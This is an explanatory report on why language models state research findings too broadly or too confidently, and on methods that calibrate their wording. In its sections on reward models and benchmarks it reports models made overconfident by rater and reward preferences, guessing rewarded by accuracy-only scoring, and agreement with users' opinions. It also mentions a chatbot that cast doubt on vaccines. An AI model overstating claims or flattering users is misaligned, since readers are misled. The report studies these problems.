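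It is harder to explain by imitation why the models in that study wrote broader conclusions than the abstracts they were given. They also generalised more than the experts who write summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Peters and colleagues found no evidence that those experts generalised more or less often than the papers they summarised. If the models were imitating anyone, it was probably people who write about research for a wider public.

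### Press releases and abstracts

University press releases are one possible source of overbroad claims. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. It checked each press release for three kinds of exaggeration, in which the release went further than the paper.

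| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A claim about humans from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Only the last of these clearly changes a claim's scope, and none requires an absolute. The strongest causal wording on the researchers' scale, "drinking wine increases cancer risk", is a generic statement.

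A model's training data could contain an exaggerated version of a finding more often than the original. Thirty-four of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to news coverage, averaging 2.7 stories each. If 81% of those stories repeated the exaggeration, the average study in this group produced about 3.2 texts with the stronger claim (the press release and 2.2 stories) and 1.5 without it (the paper and half a story). Training data that included all of these texts would contain the stronger claim about twice as often.

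Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study using press releases from 2014 and 2015. They found exaggerated causal claims in 27% of press releases and exaggerated claims about humans in 21%. News stories again tended to match the press releases on both, but not on advice. Bratton and colleagues suggest that this was partly because of how they defined exaggerated advice. For example, if a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and the press release warned readers not to eat too much of it, the warning counted as exaggeration.

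Full papers could correct these impressions, but paywalls and copyright can keep them out of the training text, so a model may be trained only on a paper's abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall gave GPT-OSS 120B whole articles from eight journals and asked it to rate how strongly each section stated the main result, from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the average rating was lowest for the discussion section. A model trained only on the abstracts would miss these more cautious statements of the result.

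The two exceptions were the journals for the humanities and social sciences, where the ratings differed little between sections. Leaving out the discussion section may therefore matter less for claims about crime than for claims about medicine. Thelwall did not test whether a model trained only on abstracts writes more confidently.

### What raters and reward models favour

The best-known evidence that preference training is a cause of overbroad claims is now old. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 test of a public reward model on questions about capital cities. The test compared the model's average scores for 30 phrasings that language models often produce.

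| Wording | Typical example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Nouakchott. | 4.03 |
| Booster | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. | 0.82 |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | −1.86 |

Zhou and colleagues then examined the human ratings behind the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). When raters compared two answers directly, they chose hedged answers less often than plain or boosted ones. So raters disliked hedges but did not favour boosters. These differences are much less striking than the gaps between the reward model's scores, which suggests that a reward model can greatly amplify raters' mild dislike of hedges.

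They also compared models from different stages of training. Base models used more hedges than boosters, as did a version of GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned but not preference-trained. After preference training, boosters were more common, even though the reward model gave them a low score. This may be because it scored hedges even lower, and most of the prompts asked the models to express their certainty. Without such a request, about 95% of answers contained neither.

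If the same pressure applies to scope, preference training should produce generics rather than absolutes. A reward model that favoured the plainest wording would score the generic "the drug helps patients" above both "the drug may help some patients", which adds a hedge and a quantifier, and "the drug always helps patients", which adds a word that strengthens the claim, as a booster does. This is an extrapolation, because a booster adds confidence while "always" adds scope, and the researchers didn't score any sentences with "all", "most" or "never".

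Newer reward models still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark and the one that Zhou and colleagues had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a wrong answer with this hedge, which at least warns the reader, but all five preferred the same answer without it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. This test, too, concerns only expressed confidence.

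The psychologists who studied 1,149 articles also ran three experiments with 1,578 people, who judged findings more important when the summary used a generic. For example, participants saw either "People with dysphoria are less sensitive to positive information in the environment" or a version that began with "some people", used the past tense and added "under certain circumstances". If raters reacted the same way to a chatbot's answers, they would reward generics. However, the experiments don't show which of the three changes mattered, and a finding can seem important without seeming well reported.

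The survey of research conclusions described earlier suggests the opposite, since few participants chose a bare generic as the best way to report a result. If raters shared that preference, training on their scores should discourage bare generics. But the survey asked people to compare wordings, while raters usually judge whole answers and may pay little attention to whether a sentence contains "most".

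Raters may also mistake a confident tone for quality. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Separate groups of people rated the answers for assertiveness, quality and errors. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer.

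This fits the finding that raters did not favour boosters, because a series of plain statements can sound assertive without "I'm certain". The correlation doesn't show that sounding assertive raises ratings, since good answers may also tend to sound more assertive. The evidence that preference training makes models more assertive is also thin. It comes mainly from Llama 2 13B, a preference-trained model that sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. They have published their data, so another researcher could check whether the assertive answers also contain more absolutes.

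### Scoring by accuracy alone

Benchmarks can also encourage confident answers, because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that most popular benchmarks reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can gain a point by guessing but can't lose one.

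Suppose a wrong answer costs L points instead. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for guessing is:

p − L × (1 − p)

The expected score is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

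"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining causes some errors even if the training text contains none. A model can learn spelling from regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the rate at which a base model invents facts should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

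The argument about scoring explains why a model might answer when it should say "I don't know", but it doesn't explain why the model would overgeneralize. Suppose a model considers it 90% likely that a drug helps patients on average and 5% likely that it helps every patient. On a benchmark with no penalty for errors, "the drug helps patients" has an expected score of 0.90. "The drug helps every patient" has an expected score of 0.05 if the grader checks scope. If the grader ignores scope, both answers score 0.90 and the model gains nothing by adding "every". If the grader accepted any true statement, a weaker claim such as "the drug helps some patients" would have the highest expected score.

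Exams could even teach models to avoid absolutes. Guides to writing exams warn that true/false statements containing "always" or "never" tend to be false, so students can guess the answer without knowing the subject. Models train on large amounts of exam material and test-taking advice, and could learn the same cue. It is unclear whether anyone has tested this directly. In a result described earlier, many models wrongly answered "no" when asked whether all the blocks on a table were red. That would fit this explanation, but the models may instead have had trouble with the word "all".

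A researcher could test for the cue with statements that stay true when "always" is added, such as "triangles have three sides." If a model marked the versions with "always" false more often, it would be reacting to the word instead of the facts. Even then, a model that does this in an exam might still write "always" in an answer about medicine.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

Some researchers have looked for the influence of language models in papers published since people began writing with them. For *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) collected 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025 and divided them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Hedges such as "may" and "suggest" were 22.8% less frequent in the later abstracts, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. With an average abstract of 177 words, that is a fall from about one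 hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

Jang and colleagues argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, they should also have used more assertive words. Only hedges became less common, which Jang and colleagues consider consistent with models removing expressions of doubt. The pattern also resembles the preferences of the raters described above, who disliked hedges but didn't favour boosters.

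However, the papers are divided by date, not by whether anyone used a model to write them. The topics of machine-learning research changed over the same years, and its writing habits may have changed too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* cites a count of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science*, which found that hedges were already becoming rarer between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The mix of conferences also changed, but that can't fully explain the decline, because hedges also fell within individual conferences, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR.

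The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If those abstracts had lost all their hedges and the rest had kept theirs, the overall rate of hedging would have fallen by 22.5%. Models could therefore explain the whole decline only if they removed almost every hedge, or if researchers at these conferences used models much more than other computer scientists did. The second is realistic, especially for papers from 2025.

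Even if models caused the decline, that would show only that they make writing more confident. It would not show that they make claims broader, or which stage of training was responsible. But these abstracts may become training text for later models, which could then learn by imitation a pattern that earlier models acquired from preference training.

### Comparing one model before and after preference training

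Most existing comparisons between base models and their trained versions measure confidence rather than overbroad claims. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained to follow instructions often reported higher confidence than base models. The average gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy was also larger, at 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base models saw two worked examples while the others received instructions. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of the fine-tuning before it.

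Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues tested which quantifiers models chose for stereotypes about real social groups. A model trained to follow instructions chose the absolute "all" less often than its base version. This is weak evidence that later training can make models more careful with absolutes, at least on a subject where developers try to prevent offensive answers.

A better test would give one model the same evidence at every stage of its training. Some developers make this possible by publishing a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) used such checkpoints to study how far models agree with a user's stated opinion. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating an opinion rose from 19 to 42 points during preference training, in which the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A similar rise in overbroad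 claims at that stage would suggest that preference training contributes to them.

The researcher could give each checkpoint the results of several hundred invented trials, such as "62 of 100 patients improved", and ask for a one-sentence conclusion. Inventing the trials would prevent the model from relying on what it had read about real drugs. Some of the results should justify an absolute about the participants, such as "none of the 100 patients reported a side effect", so that a model could not do well just by avoiding absolutes. Base models continue a text instead of answering a question, so every checkpoint would first need the same worked examples, which should use a mixture of quantifiers.

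These invented results show what each explanation predicts for the trials with exceptions. Each figure is the share of conclusions that are generics or contain an unsupported absolute.

| Main cause | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the training text | 60% generic, 3% absolute | 62% generic, 3% absolute |
| Raters who favour plain statements | 30% generic, 3% absolute | 62% generic, 3% absolute |
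| Raters who favour sweeping claims | 30% generic, 3% absolute | 40% generic, 20% absolute |

The "before" figures should come from both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If generics became common during fine-tuning, the model probably learned them from the example answers, which would also be imitation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) makes a similar point about confidence. It counts hedges and boosters in pretraining text and in four collections of example answers, and argues that models inherit the biases of both.

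Unsupported absolutes may be too rare for a few hundred conclusions to show a change, so the researcher could also measure the probability that each checkpoint gives to fixed sentences. Suppose that, after a passage in which 62 of 100 patients improved, the base model gives "most patients improved" eight times the probability of "all patients improved", and the final model gives it only twice the probability. The probability of "all" relative to "most" would then have risen fourfold, even if neither model ever wrote "all patients improved". Comparing the same two sentences at each stage would largely cancel out the effect of how common "all" and "most" are in ordinary text.

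If the change appeared during preference training, the researcher would still need to find the cause, because raters might have been rewarding shorter answers that happened to leave out the quantifier. To check, the researcher could repeat the preference training twice from the same checkpoint, using pairs of answers that differ in scope but have the same length and tone. One run would keep the raters' original choices, and the other would make the broader answer the preferred one in half of the pairs. If only the first run produced more overbroad claims, the raters' preference for broader answers would be the cause.

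## How can a model be brought to state a generalisation at the right strength?

Before a chatbot writes a general claim, the user can ask it for the facts that determine how strong the claim should be: the population studied, the proportion affected, the size of the effect, the known exceptions and the quality of the evidence. If the claim still contains "all", "always" or "never", the user can then ask the model to look for counterexamples.

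### Asking for the facts before the sentence

Suppose a model has written "Arrest stops domestic violence". If it drew on the reanalysis of five US experiments described earlier, it could answer as follows.

| What the user asks for | What the evidence says |
|---|---|
| Population | Suspects in domestic assaults in five US cities |
| Proportion | According to victims, 36% of arrested suspects reoffended and 64% did not |
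| Size of effect | 48% of the other suspects reoffended, which is 12 percentage points more |
| Known exceptions | The 36%; in Milwaukee, arrest seemed to make unemployed suspects more violent over the following year |
| Quality of evidence | Random assignment, but the reductions in police records were small and not statistically significant |

Leaving out a row can produce a misleading sentence. A model given the proportion but not the size of the effect could write "Arrest stops most suspects from reoffending", because 64% of those arrested did not reoffend. But 52% of the other suspects did not reoffend either. With all five rows, the model could write: "In experiments in five US cities, victims reported further violence by 36% of arrested suspects and 48% of the others, but police records showed no clear difference, and arrest may make some suspects more violent."

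A user can test an absolute in a draft by asking the model for counterexamples. If the draft says that arrest "never makes things worse", the user can ask for a study or a group in which it did, and the Milwaukee result may be one. The user still has to check that the study exists and that the model's description of it is accurate. Finding no counterexample doesn't prove the absolute, because, as with the rule of three, exceptions can exist without having been observed. The search can also lead to overcorrection, such as dropping a "usually" that the evidence still supports.

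Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Telling a model to stick to the source worked in Mohammadi's study. Telling it to match each conclusion to the evidence worked in Singha Roy and colleagues' study, but they also supplied the full documents and did not test the instruction separately. A general request for accuracy is a poor substitute for these instructions, since it made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalise more. Asking for the population, exceptions and counterexamples is a reasonable extension, but these results don't show that it works.

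A test of these steps would have to measure scope directly. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) compared prompts for summarising research by scoring how closely the summaries resembled a reference text in wording and meaning. Such scores can miss a change of quantifier. For example, "All patients in the trial improved" shares five of its six words with "Most patients in the trial improved".

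*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) offers a better design. It treats overgeneralisation as a separate type of error and uses texts full of narrow claims to provoke it. One example says that use of digital advisory tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter of 2025. A summary that reports only that "digital advisory adoption rose 12%" omits the region, the period and the type of client. A researcher could write similar texts about trials and count how many such limits the summaries keep with and without the five questions.

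### Making the claim less specific

Most technical methods for stating claims at the right strength add hedges. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, instead make the claim itself vaguer until the model can be confident in it. The method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question 100 times.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the answers in each group.
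3. Start a set with the most common answer and add the others one group or a few at a time, taking those closest in meaning first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, the set takes in 2019 before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.
4. At each stage, have another model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and no answer outside it.
5. Use questions with known answers to find out how many of the 100 answers a set must cover for its claims to be right often enough.

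The paper's example is the question "What is the largest US city?" Suppose the model answers Los Angeles 45 times, New York 30 times and Chicago 25 times. "Los Angeles" covers 45 answers and is wrong. Los Angeles and New York together cover 75, and the claim "The largest city in the United States is a coastal city" fits both but not Chicago. If step 5 shows that a set must cover at least 70 answers, the model gives this claim. It is true, since New York is the largest city and is on the coast, but it doesn't answer the question very well.

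Step 5 is what makes the method "conformal", a term for statistical techniques that guarantee a maximum error rate. For each level of coverage, the researchers test the hypothesis that the error rate is above a chosen limit ε, and they keep only the levels at which they can reject it. The result is a guarantee of this form:

probability(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

If ε is 0.4 and α is 0.05, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of choosing a level at which no more than 40% of claims are wrong. The guarantee applies only to questions like those used to choose the level, so a level chosen using trivia questions might not meet that limit on medical ones.

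In the tests, Llama 3 8B answered the questions and GPT-4o wrote the vaguer claims. On SimpleQA, where GPT-4o scores 38.2%, the small model's vaguer answers were right more often than GPT-4o's specific ones. They also did better than a version of Llama that declined to answer when unsure. One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Llama's first answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". Without the words "central or eastern", the answer was right.

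The comparison with GPT-4o is generous, because the graders accepted any relevant answer consistent with the truth, however vague. Jiang and colleagues found that the answers carried steadily less information as accuracy rose. Whether the added accuracy is worth the lost information depends on the reader. "A cultural centre of Ukraine" is useless for filling in a form but fine for someone who wants to know which country's music to look up.

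The steady trade-off is still better than simply asking. When the researchers told the model to rewrite its answer so that it could be more confident, it often produced claims that said very little. They also trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples of the full procedure to do the rewriting without taking 100 samples. When instructed to reach higher levels of confidence, from "guess" to "certain", the trained model made claims from biographies more accurate. The untrained model followed these instructions inconsistently.

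### Matching hedges to confidence

The more common approach keeps the answer and changes how sure it sounds. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to do this. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, needs no information about which answers are correct.

Researchers collected ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 trivia questions. They measured confidence in each answer as the share of the other answers that did not contradict it. They then converted that share into words, using research on how people understand them. For example, a share between 55% and 70% became "likely", and one above 90% became "certain". They had another model add these words to the answers, then trained the original model on the results. Making the data took 15 hours, and training took about two and a half hours on a single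 processor.

The score for this method compares how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. If a model states an answer without hedging (1.0) but gives it in only 30% of samples (0.3), the gap is 0.7 and the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The final score is the average over ten bands of confidence, so a model whose tone is unrelated to its consistency gets about 0.5, and a perfect match gets 1. These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

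| Questions | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 (23.6%) | 0.58 (24.9%) | 0.78 (21.9%) |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 (44.7%) | 0.60 (48.0%) | 0.76 (41.4%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 (66.1%) | 0.59 (69.2%) | 0.77 (65.7%) |

Prompting the model to hedge barely helped, while tuning closed about half of the gap to a perfect score, including on two sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Eikema and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, which is fair relative to the ordinary prompt, but the tuned model was 3 to 6.6 percentage points less accurate than the model prompted to hedge. When tuning worsened the match between the model's hedging and its consistency, the largest drops came on questions that it answered consistently, where it had become too tentative.

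The wording of the labels also causes a problem, because the procedure labels an answer "impossible" when no more than 10% of the other samples agree with it. If a model names a different film director in each of ten attempts, all ten names are labelled impossible, even if one of them is right. On PopQA, the tuned model attached "impossible" to 34% of its answers and "almost impossible" to another 20%. An answer can match the model's own uncertainty by this measure and still report it badly, because a person with ten equally good guesses would say "I don't know". Eikema and colleagues got a slightly higher score (0.80) with a milder list that started at "highly improbable", so better wording need not lower the score.

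Yeh and colleagues rewrite each answer after the model has given it, so the model needs no retraining. Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration, starts with an estimate of confidence. The estimate that worked best was how many of 20 sampled answers had the same meaning. Models can be consistently wrong, so the researchers correct the estimate using questions with known answers:

log-odds(corrected) = w × log-odds(measured) + b

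The values of w and b are those that best fit the known answers. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.7, for example, a measured confidence of 90% becomes 60%, and 50% becomes 33%. The program then looks up five hedges that convey about that much confidence, and a language model draws on them to rewrite the answer. The researchers built the list of hedges by asking three leading models for expressions and having three smaller models rate how confident each one sounds in a sentence.

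The researchers tested the method on five models and three sets of questions. When it used agreement between samples, the method reduced calibration error, the average gap between how sure answers sounded and how often they were right, by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. It also reduced how surprised readers would be by the truth, by 22% on multiple-choice questions and by 66% on the other two sets. The method did much better than asking the models to hedge.

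The "readers" in this test were the same three small models that had rated the hedges. Because the list was fitted to these models, the gains probably look larger than they would to human readers. The researchers did check the models' ratings against human ratings in an existing dataset.

### Do uncertainty words keep their meaning?

Adjusting hedges helps only if "probably" means roughly the same thing each time. Liu and Cohan (2026) ran a lenient test of this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it always used the word at the same level of confidence, so they ignored the human meanings. For each of 13 models, on 11 sets of questions, they measured how consistent the model's answers were when it used each expression.

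Within a set of questions, the word GPT-5 used predicted its confidence fairly well, with an average error of 11 percentage points. On a different set, the error rose to 26 points. Across the 13 models, the average error ranged from 8 to 16 points on the same set and from 12 to 29 points on different ones. Someone who learns what a chatbot means by "likely" from its answers about history may therefore misjudge it in answers about medicine.

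Models also used different words at nearly the same level of confidence. The order of the words by confidence appeared stable across sets of questions, but much of this stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between orders was 0.88 when the researchers counted unhedged sentences as a category and 0.27 when they left them out. A hedge from this model indicates that it was less sure than usual, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information.

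Liu and Cohan then tried a prompt telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty. This prompt had improved the match with human meanings in earlier work, but here it made the expressions harder to tell apart in all four models reported.

Readers also differ in how much confidence they see in a hedged answer. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages how confident a model seemed in 80 hedged answers. English speakers gave a range for each answer, averaging 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers saw more confidence than most others did in the least certain answers, and Japanese speakers saw less in the most certain ones. A list of hedges built for English readers could therefore mislead speakers of other languages when translated.

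The same study compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model's internal probabilities were the best guide, followed by agreement between repeated answers, the model's choice of words and, last, a percentage stated by the model. This supports the earlier advice to ask a question several times and compare the answers rather than ask the model for its confidence.

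### Confident about the wrong thing

All of these methods measure a model's confidence in its answer, not how many people the answer applies to. Suppose a drug relieves back pain on average, but 38 of the 100 patients in its trial did not improve. If a model says "The drug relieves back pain" every time someone asks whether the drug works, its confidence is 100%, and that confidence is justified. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would label the answer "certain", and Yeh and colleagues' method would leave it sounding confident. Neither method would add that 38 patients did not improve.

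The measure of confidence can even favour an absolute. Suppose a model describes the trial ten times, writing "patients improve" six times, "most patients improve" three times and "all patients improve" once. Eikema and colleagues count an answer as supported if the others don't contradict it. Taken literally, neither of the weaker statements contradicts "all patients improve", because both would still be true if everyone improved. All nine other answers therefore support the absolute, which would be labelled "certain". If the procedure instead counted the answers that imply the absolute, it would find none. This change would be easy, but it would work only when the model varies its wording, because a model that wrote "all" every time would pass both checks.

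Adding a hedge afterwards wouldn't help, since hedges don't narrow a claim's scope. *Generics in science communication* suggests that models write overly broad summaries because they read generics in their sources more broadly than the researchers intended. If so, a model would be confident in the broader claim, and matching its tone to its confidence wouldn't correct it.

Making claims less specific comes closer to getting their strength right, because it changes what a sentence says about the world. But a vaguer word can make a claim stronger. Replacing "Los Angeles" with "a coastal city" makes an answer safer to assert, while changing "the drug helps women" to "the drug helps adults" makes the claim riskier because it covers more people. A model that learned only to choose vaguer words could therefore broaden a claim when the aim is to weaken it. The calibration step would catch this if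 the graders checked scope, but the trivia questions in the study gave them no reason to.

A simple way round much of this may be to ask the model about scope directly. Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 times what percentage of patients improve, and the answers run from 55% to 75%. The claim "more than half of patients improve" fits all of them. Conformal linguistic calibration would then choose the quantifier, and its guarantee would apply to the quantifier too, provided the researcher had set the level using trials with known results. The first questions in the procedure for users serve the same purpose, since they make the model specify a population and a proportion before it writes a sentence that could hide them.

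### What too much hedging costs

A hedge is informative only if the model leaves it out elsewhere. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, of which 80 are well supported and 20 are doubtful. If it writes "may" in all 100, the word doesn't help a reader tell which claims are doubtful, because each claim with "may" still has a 20% chance of being doubtful. If it writes "may" in 18 of the doubtful claims and 4 of the others, 82% of the claims with "may" are doubtful, compared with 3% of those without it.

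Too much hedging on a settled question creates false balance. The audit describes a chatbot that made the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines seem open to debate, and a reader who believes this may go without the vaccine. Understating how widely a claim applies can also mislead. "Some patients may benefit" is true of a drug that helps nearly everyone who takes it, but a patient who reads it could reasonably refuse the drug.

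Lower trust is a problem only when the claim deserved more. Readers should trust a claim less if it rests on two small trials, and Liu and Cohan cite research in which people were better at judging a model's credibility when it put its confidence into words. But some users tell developers that they find caveats annoying, and raters mark hedged answers down. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company responded to user feedback by changing GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary "caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". In principle, that update could reduce both excessive hedging and overstatement, but OpenAI did not explain in the notes how it distinguished unnecessary caveats from useful ones.

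### What developers' written rules ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave. The October 2025 version says the assistant should be "forthright about uncertainty or limitations" (OpenAI, 2025). It also says that where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, the assistant should answer plainly, "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". Its example of an excessive qualification is calling it "a complex question" whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

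These rules concern confidence and balance. An unsupported "always" would more clearly break a rule against factual errors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline, the lowest level of authority. OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in the question about how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits.

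Anthropic trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of principles for their behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes the company as saying it trained Claude 4 to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Honesty covers overstatement in principle, but an auditor could more easily check a specific rule such as "do not write 'all' if you know of an exception".

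Written rules also don't show how a model actually behaves. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says it is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the company's own test of compliance. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer against the rules on a scale of 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. The overall compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

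The model that did the grading also received the highest score, although people had checked the marking criteria against sample answers. Guo and Wolfe report improvement in honesty and transparency, among other areas, but they warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how often such questions come up. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points in the document, an average of fewer than three each. Even a perfect score on the prompts about uncertainty would not show how often a model writes "always" when the evidence supports "usually".
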